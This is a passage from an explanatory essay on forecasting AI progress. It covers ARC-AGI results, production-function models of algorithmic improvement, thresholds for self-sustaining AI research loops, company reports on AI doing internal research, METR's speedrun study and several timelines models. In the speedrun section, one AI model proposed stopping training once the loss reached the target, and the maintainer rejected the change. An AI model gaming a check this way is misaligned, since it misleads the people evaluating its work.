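
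### ARC-AGI as a test

Chollet designed ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find many of the puzzles easy. Critics cited the test as evidence that language models would need new ideas, because recalling training text doesn't help much with a rule that appears in only one puzzle.

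For years, scaling alone did little to raise scores on Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmark. GPT-3 scored about 0% in 2020, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much stronger model, scored about 5% in 2024. At the end of that year, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored more than 75%, which Chollet called a genuine breakthrough. He then released a harder second version, on which the best AI systems scored about 3% in May 2025 and more than 90% in 2026.

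Forecasters who rely on inputs can point to the speed of the second rise. Companies took roughly a year to solve a test that was supposed to expose a basic weakness, and they did it with language models, reinforcement learning and a lot of compute, without replacing the paradigm. A forecast from May 2025 that assumed solving the puzzles would require a rare idea would have been badly wrong.

Critics can point instead to the first rise, which came only when researchers changed the method, after four years in which larger models achieved almost nothing. This suggests that the idea mattered rather than the scale. That is a fair account of the first version of the test, but it doesn't show that the idea was independent of effort. Several companies released reasoning models within months of one another, and all had large research staffs and plenty of compute.

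Sutskever has a different explanation for high scores in general. Companies tend to reinforce the skills that popular tests measure. He compares a model to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers by practicing for 10,000 hours. Another student who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career, because they learn quickly. A company can likewise generate an almost unlimited supply of practice puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI. A high score then shows that the model has learned this kind of puzzle, but is weaker evidence of how quickly it would learn something unfamiliar.

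This objection has some force, but critics can raise it against any test once a model passes. The results are strong evidence against the claim that these puzzles needed an approach beyond language models, but only weak evidence against Sutskever's claim that models learn less efficiently than people, because the scores don't measure how much practice a model needed. Testing that claim would require limiting practice, for example by giving people and models the same few hours with an unfamiliar job.

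### What would count against each position

| Position | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Rare ideas come sooner with more effort | Effort on new approaches grows several-fold a year for a decade, but major ideas come no more often |
| Effort stays with the current approach | Company records show that spending on alternatives has grown about as fast as total research spending |
| Some ideas need one person's long thought | Groups that start late and divide the work keep finding the major ideas |
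| Most progress comes from small steps (Hanson) | AI citations are much more uneven than those of other fields, or two very large advances come in a row |
| Language models can't reach AGI (Byrnes) | A language model founds a company and builds it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help |
| Extrapolating from current scaling is the best forecast (Alexander) | Scaling stalls and companies fail for years to find a replacement |

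Hanson himself named both observations in his row, and Byrnes uses the company as an example of what AGI could do and current systems could not. Researchers could run the citation test now because the data are public, but the spending records exist only inside the companies.

The dates of future discoveries will provide only limited evidence about whether rare ideas depend on inputs. In the waiting-time example, the probability that nobody finds the idea within four years is 92% if effort makes no difference and 23% if the rate of discovery triples every year. Four years without the idea would therefore favor the critics by a factor of four, while finding it in that time would favor the production function by a factor of about ten. In practice the evidence would be weaker, because these factors depend on the assumed 2% starting chance, and critics and forecasters would first have to agree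 on which discoveries count as a new paradigm.

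## What happens when AI systems supply the research labor?

So far, staff, chips and results in AI research have grown together, but AI systems that do research could break this pattern. A company can run thousands of copies of a model, so its research labor could grow much faster than its staff or its chips. If algorithmic improvements come from effort, as the Jones equation assumes, they should then come noticeably faster. If they depend mainly on a few people's insights or on larger training runs, the additional labor should make little difference.

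Unlike hired labor, AI labor is also a product of the research. A better algorithm leads to a more capable model, which can do better research. Writers often call this loop recursive self-improvement. In a note for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham point out that some people use the term for any such feedback, while others reserve it for research that needs no people. They and their co-authors ask the more precise question of whether AI progress would still speed up if the number of people and chips stopped growing.

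### When the loop sustains itself

In the Jones equation, dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ, a 1% rise in efficiency raises the speed of improvement by φ percent. If AI systems do some of the research, there is a second effect. Suppose 1% more efficiency makes models *s* percent more capable, and 1% more capability raises research effort by *u* percent. The speed of improvement then rises by another λ · u · s percent. Growth accelerates if the speed of improvement rises by a larger percentage than efficiency itself:

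φ + λ · u · s > 1

Subtracting φ from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ gives the condition that Cunningham and colleagues use, where *r* is the return to research, λ/(1−φ):

r · u · s > 1

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which φ and λ are both 0.5 and efficiency had been tripling every year when staff and chips stopped growing.

| u · s | Rise in efficiency after five years |
|---|---|
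| 0 (AI does no research) | 14 times |
| 0.6 | 41 times |
| 1 | 243 times |
| 1.2 | 2,900 times |

Since *r* is 1 here, progress accelerates only if u · s is above 1. When u · s is 0.6, the loop still nearly triples the five-year gain. At 1.2, the formula reaches infinity after about nine years, so some limit it leaves out would have to stop the growth first.

The condition also implies that AI systems could do all the research and progress could still slow down, if each improvement were much harder to find than the last. The mathematician I. J. Good, by contrast, wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion.

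### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of the combined benchmark score that Ho and colleagues built in 2025. They treat each point on the index as the same proportional gain in capability, so *u* is roughly the percentage rise in research effort from one more point. Comparing models, they find that the index rises by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, or 15 points for a tenfold increase. They assume that better algorithms raise it just as much, which makes *s* 6.5. With their estimate of 1 for *r*, the condition becomes:

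u > 1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Each additional point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the company would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence about *u*, so they estimate it from a survey. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not found a clear benefit from AI on engineering tasks. Anthropic's staff later reported in the survey that AI made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

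The fourfold figure is probably too high. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports it as the median estimate from 130 research employees, who compared their output using a model called Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. The calculation also pairs the productivity gain from Mythos Preview with the score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

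More importantly, the condition applies to all research effort, which includes more than people's time. If labor has a one-third weight, as the spending data suggest, quadrupling labor raises effort about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that research output rises by less than the gain on human tasks, but their 9% figure does not adjust for this.

An average could also hide a recent increase. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the gain per point rose from 6% to 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think *u* has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

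The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table keeps *s* at 6.5 and assumes research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Rise in effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.6 | 24% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |
| 50 times | 3.6 | 4% |

At the tenfold gain that Anson Ho considers most likely, 9% per point would be enough. However, a tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with an *s* of 6.5, because better algorithms alone would then add 15 points a year. That is almost as much as Anthropic's models gained from algorithms and compute together between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, a period of more than a year. If algorithms did improve tenfold, each gain in effective compute was probably worth fewer points, which would raise the threshold again.

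Cunningham and colleagues also estimate *u* from spending. They model the AI workforce as the number of copies a company runs, adjusted for quality. Older estimates of how training compute trades off against inference compute imply that one more point on the index is equivalent to running 15% to 30% more copies. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes to running the copies gives the rise in total effort. For total effort to rise by 15%, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on AI labor. No company publishes this share. If it is far below half, either the loop is weak or companies spend less on AI labor than it is worth.

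The calibration leaves out two other loops. Better algorithms can make AI researchers cheaper to run, and better AI can earn or attract money that buys more chips. These loops add to the first, so together they could push progress over the threshold even if none could alone. However, if many algorithms help only in larger training runs, *s* is below 6.5 when compute is fixed. In their METR note, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

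### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has published more about AI's role in its research than most companies. In *When AI builds itself*, it reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. It says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines measure quantity rather than quality.

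In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that individual researchers who produce eight times as much code are still more than twice as productive. His model gives a gain of 2.83 times, the square root of 8, as one would expect if coding had been half of a researcher's work and the other half had not sped up. The result barely depends on how easily coding can replace other work. When it can't, researchers gain less from each additional line, but they must also be coding more than eight times as fast to produce that much code in less time, and the two effects nearly cancel. The result assumes that the additional code is as useful as the old code. Spread over 16 points, a 2.83-fold gain is about 7% per point.

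In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where no person is involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes level 3 as AI doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

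According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its July work records. It sorted them into categories, 378 of them in the most detailed breakdown. Claude models studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The index therefore depends on one Claude model's judgment of how much others contributed.

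Even an accurate index would not show how much faster research goes. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025), a different economist from Charles Jones, argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it does, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the remaining bottlenecks. If research consists of a fixed list of tasks, and AI does 26% of the work instantly while the rest takes as long as before, research goes only 1.35 times as fast. It would go four times as fast if AI cut the time for 90% of the work to a sixth. Anthropic has already met one such bottleneck, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

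In July 2026, OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in coding inference. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable to researchers, but the increase is in an input to research and doesn't show how many more improvements the company finds.

### What agents add to a well-optimized program

METR (2026) tested directly whether more AI labor produces more improvements. The study used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes.

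METR first estimated what an improvement costs when people find it. Two frequent contributors said that six of their records had taken them about 142 hours and together sped up training by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind the other records, and raised those estimates because the model's estimates for these six were too low. It settled on about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each 1%.

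METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to spend on their own running costs and on chips. The models worked for up to five days, starting from a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. METR calculated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the model and a person would achieve the same speedup. Above that budget, hiring people is the better choice.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of zero because their apparent gains turned out to be noise when METR retimed their programs. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The final programs of the two strongest, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were about 1.5% and 1% faster than the starting record, roughly the gain from one or two typical human contributions.

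The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work, so METR repeated the calculation with two other values. The model and the person achieve the same speedup at the horizon, so dividing the horizon by what a person's work costs per 1% of speedup gives the model's speedup at that budget.

| Human cost of each 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
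| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

The models' returns ran out quickly, as the gain columns show. Opus 4.8 gained 1.3% with its first $3,300 and almost nothing with the rest of its budget. GPT-5.5 made no measurable progress after its first $2,300. For people, by contrast, the cost of each 1% gain stayed about the same for more than a year.

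The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the models' ideas were good enough to accept, but those ideas produced only 50% to 60% of the speedup. He described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" that would help little on other models. He rejected a change that stopped training as soon as the loss reached the target. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the model found by examining its own training logs.

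The study may understate what agents can do for several reasons. Each curve comes from a single run. The starting record already included improvements made by AI, so some of the easiest gains were gone. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of most models' costs, and a better setup would probably waste less, though METR doubts that it would raise the maximum speedup. The study also tested agents working alone, and a person and an agent working together might do much better than either would alone. Companies have since released stronger models.

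In the study, people needed about the same effort for each 1% speedup when training took 3 minutes as when it took 1.5. Taken literally, this means φ in the Jones equation is about 1, so any help from AI at all would produce a self-sustaining acceleration. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The finding covers only one doubling of speed and leaves out the work of outside researchers whose published ideas the contributors used.

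### Low-hanging and high-hanging improvements

Anthropic has measured much larger gains in its own test, in which each new model tries to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the size of the gain depends on how much the starting program can be improved. The speedrun program had already been through 78 records, so it had much less room for improvement.

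Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer a simple explanation for this difference. They compare the possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while a person can reach them all. If *h* is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share left on the tree is:

h · e^(−p·x − q·y) + (1 − h) · e^(−p·x)

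Here *x* is the money spent on people, *y* is the money spent on agents, and *p* and *q* are the rates at which people and agents find apples. Suppose agents can reach 30% of the apples and find them five times as fast as people for the same money (*p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.5). The table shows the share of apples that people and agents would each pick working alone.

| Money spent | Agents alone | People alone |
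|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 10% |
| 2.3 | 21% | 21% |
| 5 | 28% | 39% |
| 10 | 30% | 63% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is 2.3, but a company that wanted the most improvement for its money would switch to people earlier, after spending about 1.1 on agents. By then the agents have already found the easiest improvements, and another dollar spent on people yields as much as another dollar spent on agents.

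The Jones equation describes the state of knowledge with one number, *A*, so it doesn't distinguish improvements that were easy to find from those that were hard to find. Most forecasts therefore treat better AI as a lasting increase in research effort, which makes progress permanently faster. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of AI models brings a one-time jump, after which progress returns to the rate at which people find the remaining improvements. Running the same agent twice doesn't double the gain. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that one such jump is worth between a week and a month of professional work, based on a loose reading of the evidence from March 2026.

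Examples from the same period fit this description. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on code that trains a small language model. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. The mathematician Terence Tao said that AI had helped solve about 50 of the problems posed by Paul Erdős, with some 600 still open. He expected the next big advance in models to solve a few more.

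The model leaves out effects that would make agents more valuable, such as people's discoveries putting new improvements within agents' reach and agents helping people work faster. Companies also release new models so often that a series of jumps might look like smooth growth. Progress could still become self-sustaining if each generation of models found enough improvements to raise the next generation's reach by more than its own had risen. That depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the reach of current models, which nobody has measured.

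If Cunningham and Shetty are right, the number of agents is a poor measure of research effort. Anthropic had about 30,000 of them doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Counting each one as a researcher would greatly overstate the increase in labor if they all look for the same easy improvements, because most of them would then add little.

### Narrow acceleration

AI progress might speed up only on tasks where a program can easily check the result. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into research. Algorithmic efficiency could therefore improve faster without models improving any faster at work that is hard to score.

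Within AI research, too, some ideas are quicker to test than others. An agent can test a faster way of running a model in minutes, but a company may learn whether a new model design works only after an expensive training run. If agents improve only the algorithms they can test quickly, progress may come in a spurt that ends once the parts they haven't improved use most of the compute.

Anthropic's results already show a difference of this kind. The company looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. In 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the models were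 useful for catching mistakes but rarely improved on good judgment. On the training-speed test, which is scored by measured time, models went from below to far above the level of a skilled person in under a year.

Anthropic replies that judgment may matter less than critics think. It accepts that ideas like the Transformer arrive years apart, but argues that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that AI systems now do this well. If so, automating routine work would speed up most of the progress that forecasters measure, even if the rare ideas didn't come any sooner.

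Comparing trends would help to show whether an acceleration is narrow. If it is, the time needed to match GPT-2 would fall faster than before, while scores on tasks that only experts can judge would follow their old trend. Economic data are harder to interpret. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. This fits a narrow acceleration, but it also fits slow adoption of broadly capable systems.

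Records of where improvements come from also help show what AI research labor can do. In the speedrun, anyone can inspect each change. In April 2026, METR counted four recent records credited to AI agents, and Cunningham and Shetty describe two of them as standard techniques worth about 1% each. The best human contributions have been much larger. Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's parameters during training, cut the time by 21% in 2024, and developers have since used it to train models thousands of times larger. If an agent invented something comparable, that would be strong evidence that AI isn't limited to the easier improvements. Researchers would have to rule out that the model had already seen the idea, because when METR started agents from an older record, some of them used improvements that people had published later.

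Researchers can also check whether what agents find in small tests works elsewhere. Anthropic gave a group of agents the open AI safety problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve, compared with 23% for two people working for about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

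Faster progress in one narrow area might spread to others. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a system built only to raise benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost every other kind of work.

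## How do forecasters turn inputs into dates?

Forecasters predict when AI will reach a milestone, such as doing all the programming at an AI company, by estimating compute, research labor and algorithmic progress and projecting them forward. They combine training compute and algorithmic efficiency into effective compute, estimate how much of it the milestone requires, and find the year in which a developer is projected to have that much.

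### From effective compute to a year

The best-known early forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". Cotra wanted to predict when transformative AI would arrive, which she defined as AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much compute a developer would need to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, mostly by comparing AI models with the human brain. Her estimates varied enormously, and the highest was based on all the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution.

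According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10^23 FLOPs, and the milestone lay roughly twelve orders of magnitude away. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the time left is:

years = log(compute needed / compute used today) / log(yearly growth factor)

Cotra's growth rates multiply to a factor of 3.6 a year, which would close the gap in about 22 years, in 2042. Her own median was about 2050, partly because she expected growth in spending and efficiency to level off.

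Astral Codex Ten compares her rates with those of Epoch AI, which estimates that effective compute grows about 10.7-fold a year. The table shows the simple formula's result for each combination.

| Growth rates used | Compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 2042 |
| Epoch AI's for compute only | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 2038 |
| Epoch AI's for algorithms only | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 2033 |
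| Epoch AI's for both | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 2032 |

The forecast date depends most on the rate of algorithmic progress. At Cotra's growth rate, a 100-fold error in the estimate of the compute needed shifts the date by less than four years, though most of her report is about that estimate.

### Where the models get their algorithmic progress

Cotra's forecast extrapolates algorithmic progress as a trend, with efficiency doubling every two to three years regardless of how many researchers work on it. Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework instead models algorithmic progress as a result of research inputs. It divides software and hardware research into many tasks, and AI systems take over more of them as effective compute grows. The automated tasks and the compute for experiments determine the research effort, which a Jones-type equation converts into efficiency. According to an earlier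 Astral Codex Ten essay, Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%.

Davidson's settings gave a date of 2040 for artificial general intelligence according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), or 2043 according to the *Astral Codex Ten* essay. John Crox updated the framework in 2025. Faster input growth alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the compute needed for full automation, because AI systems could already do a few percent of AI research tasks, moved it from 2040 to 2032. With both changes, the date was about 2030.

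*GATE* also calculates how fast the inputs grow. A planner decides how much to invest in chips and in hardware and software research to maximize people's consumption over time. AI then automates work, output rises, and the planner reinvests part of it. Building factories and data centers too quickly costs extra, which slows this cycle. With its median settings, the model reaches artificial general intelligence in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. Like Davidson's framework, it infers the compute requirement from the brain, so its date probably depends heavily on that number too. Doubts about whether AI will pay off can also delay artificial general intelligence, because a cautious planner invests less.

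The AI Futures Project used METR's time horizon instead of the comparison with the brain. Its model has three research inputs: compute for experiments, coding labor and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Once a company has more experiments ready than it has the compute to run, faster coding helps less and less, but better taste still makes each experiment more valuable.

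The date in this model depends most on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the project, thinks it should be, since a system that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If he assumes every doubling is equally hard, his date for full automation of coding moves five years later, to 2034. If he also assumes the faster pace since 2024, about one doubling every four months, the date is 2030.

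Thomas Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle this question, and that the parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he drops the time horizon and cuts the number of parameters from 33 to 8. His model relates the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, *f*, directly to effective compute:

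f / (1 − f) = (effective compute / E)^v

*E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly more compute leads to more automation. Going from 50% to 99% of tasks takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute at the fast end of Kwa's range for *v*, and 240 million times at the slow end. At the model's initial growth of 13-fold a year, those increases would take 2.7 and 7.5 years. The other parameter with a large effect is φ, since stronger diminishing returns to research delay the date. The weight on labor matters little, because compute and automated labor both grow quickly.

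| Model | Source of better algorithms | Milestone and date | What moves the date most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | Fixed trend | Transformative AI, about 2050 | Rate of algorithmic progress |
| Davidson (2023) | Research effort, partly automated | Artificial general intelligence, 2040 or 2043 | Compute needed for full automation |
| *GATE* (2025) | Research spending chosen within the model | Artificial general intelligence, 2034 | Probably the compute needed for full automation |
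| AI Futures Project (December 2025) | Experiments, coding and research taste | An AI far better at coding than a company's staff, December 2031 | Whether time-horizon doublings get easier |
| METR (2026) | Human and automated labor, and compute | 99% of AI research tasks, late 2032 | Speed of automation and φ |

The dates in the table are forecasts of different milestones. The models also share many estimates, including Epoch AI's growth rates and METR's measurements, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

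### If compute growth slows

A forecaster who simply extends a trend in capability expects it to continue whatever happens to the inputs. In the production approach, slower growth in compute slows capability growth both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, puts dates on this loss. They estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, then used the company's own spending projections to 2030, reported by The Information. For the years after 2030, they held growth at the rate projected for 2029 to 2030. They also assumed that the amount of computing a dollar buys would keep growing at its past yearly rate. On this path, compute grows roughly as fast as in the past until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

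On the old trend, AI systems would complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2029. With the slowdown, they would do so in 2033, and an 80% success rate would come seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because a larger part of the work falls after the slowdown. For example, if the growth rate of the time horizon halves at the start of 2028, a milestone that was due one year after that arrives one year late, and a milestone that was due four years after that arrives four years late.

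The first of the three assumptions behind these delays is that each 1% increase in effective compute keeps raising the time horizon by the same percentage. In tests on two families of models, a single slope fitted well, but the gains flattened somewhat for the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this flattening, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

They also assumed that algorithmic progress adjusts to slower compute growth almost immediately. This is reasonable if λ is near 1. If λ and φ are both 0.5, as in the earlier example, efficiency would take longer to adjust and the delays would build up more gradually.

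Assuming that experimental compute is the only research input has the largest effect, and it rules out any acceleration from AI research labor. Kwa's model also assumes that compute growth slows from 2.6-fold a year before 2029 to 2-fold in 2030 and less after that, and that human staff grows by only 10% a year. It still reaches 99% automation in late 2032, partly because AI labor keeps adding to research effort. I find neither extreme convincing because the evidence on whether labor can replace experiments is poor.

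There are good reasons to expect spending growth to slow. The AI Futures Project notes that revenue at the leading AI companies was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Because spending has to be funded by revenue or by investors who expect revenue, it can't grow this fast for much longer unless AI takes over most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues list power and capital as possible limits, and other forecasters add chip production and the time needed to build larger data centers.

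Kokotajlo gives another reason to expect slower progress. He thinks the faster trend since 2024 may come from companies scaling up reinforcement learning from a very small share of training compute. Once reinforcement learning uses most of that compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. He wrote in December 2025 that a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

### The forecasting record

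Cotra predicted in 2020 that AI would improve mainly through larger training runs, and that progress would be smooth enough to measure in effective compute. Astral Codex Ten considers these predictions largely correct and says her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. But her rates imply that effective compute would rise 600-fold from 2020 to 2025, while Epoch AI's rates imply a 140,000-fold rise. By that measure, the field reached in 2025 the level she had forecast for 2029.

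Cotra wrote that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress. Her main source was the AlexNet study by Hernandez and Brown, whose result amounts to a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered this to about 1.3-fold because she expected progress to be harder on a transformative system than on a simple benchmark. Even 1.7-fold would have been too low, because AlexNet's performance was an easy target by then.

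Cotra's main mistake may have been underestimating algorithmic progress, but this is less certain than the essay implies. The threefold gain comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, and if selection bias inflated that estimate as much as Whitfill's evidence suggests it might have, the true rate could be even lower than Cotra's. Developers' actual compute is much easier to check, and her estimate of it was too low by a smaller amount.

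Critics noticed the weakness at the time. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that a complicated model could depend on one or two guessed numbers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, objected that Cotra's forecast was overconfident because it used a single value for algorithmic efficiency instead of a range. The forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

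The AI Futures Project made the opposite error. The timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025, predicted an AI far better at coding than a company's staff by January 2027. By December 2025, its new model put the same milestone in December 2031. Of the five-year difference, about one year came from updated estimates of how the time horizon would grow. The other four came from the treatment of research inputs:

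| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research and smaller gains from early AI assistance | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experimental compute added as an input | 1 year |

The old model implicitly set φ to 1, so an AI that doubled research output would have permanently doubled the growth rate of efficiency. The project noticed this assumption only afterwards, and says that better modeling changed its forecast more than new evidence did.

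Kwa's model allows a rough check against 2026. It assumes that AI could do 25% to 50% of AI research tasks in January, which would make researchers 1.3 to 2 times as productive. Kwa later estimated that AI made Anthropic's engineers 2.83 times as productive that spring. The model reaches that level in spring 2027 with mid-range parameters and in May 2026 with the fastest ones. If the estimate is right, Anthropic is near the fast end of the forecast, but it is only one leading company.

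None of this tests whether the models convert effective compute into the right milestones, because most of the predicted dates are still in the future. The AI Futures Project credits earlier forecasters who reasoned from the brain's computing power, such as Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, with a surprisingly good record. But Kurzweil's date is 2029 and Legg's is 2028, so their forecasts look good only if we already expect AI to reach human level soon. In 1988, Hans Moravec forecast human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, which was wrong, and he later changed the date to 2040.

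### What the models leave out

Most of these models contain no separate term for data. *GATE* also treats algorithmic progress as equally valuable at every scale, which the evidence on the Transformer contradicts. The AI Futures Project assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. Eli Lifland, who works on the model, moved his own median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for possible data shortages and undiscovered mistakes in the model.

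Ideas whose arrival can't be predicted from inputs are harder to model. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Cotra's report on the grounds that a new paradigm could not be counted as algorithmic progress. No amount of money would have bought an airplane in 1900, but by 1920 airplanes were for sale. He expected such a shift to bring advanced AI sooner than Cotra's date, while critics like Sutskever think progress may have to wait for one. Astral Codex Ten argues that no such shift has happened since 2020 and counts the reasoning models of 2024 as only a modest change in the trend.

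Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. He defines a wall as compute and labor growth slowing around 2030, researchers finding no better model designs, and companies running out of useful new ways to apply compute. So far, companies have moved from pretraining to human feedback, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Each had to be invented or adapted before anyone could scale it. A forecaster who extends past efficiency growth therefore assumes that researchers will keep finding such methods, even if the model has no term for them.

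Forecasters usually account for the possibility of a missing idea outside their equations. Cotra gave a 10% chance that none of her compute estimates would be enough. Kokotajlo, who has considered modeling new paradigms as a yearly chance that the trend changes, still gives a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence will not exist in 2050. A 25% chance that AI needs a missing idea, combined with a 5% chance of finding it each year from 2026, would give a similar result, about 7%. However, we can't use data on chips and staff to check whether 25% and 5% are reasonable.
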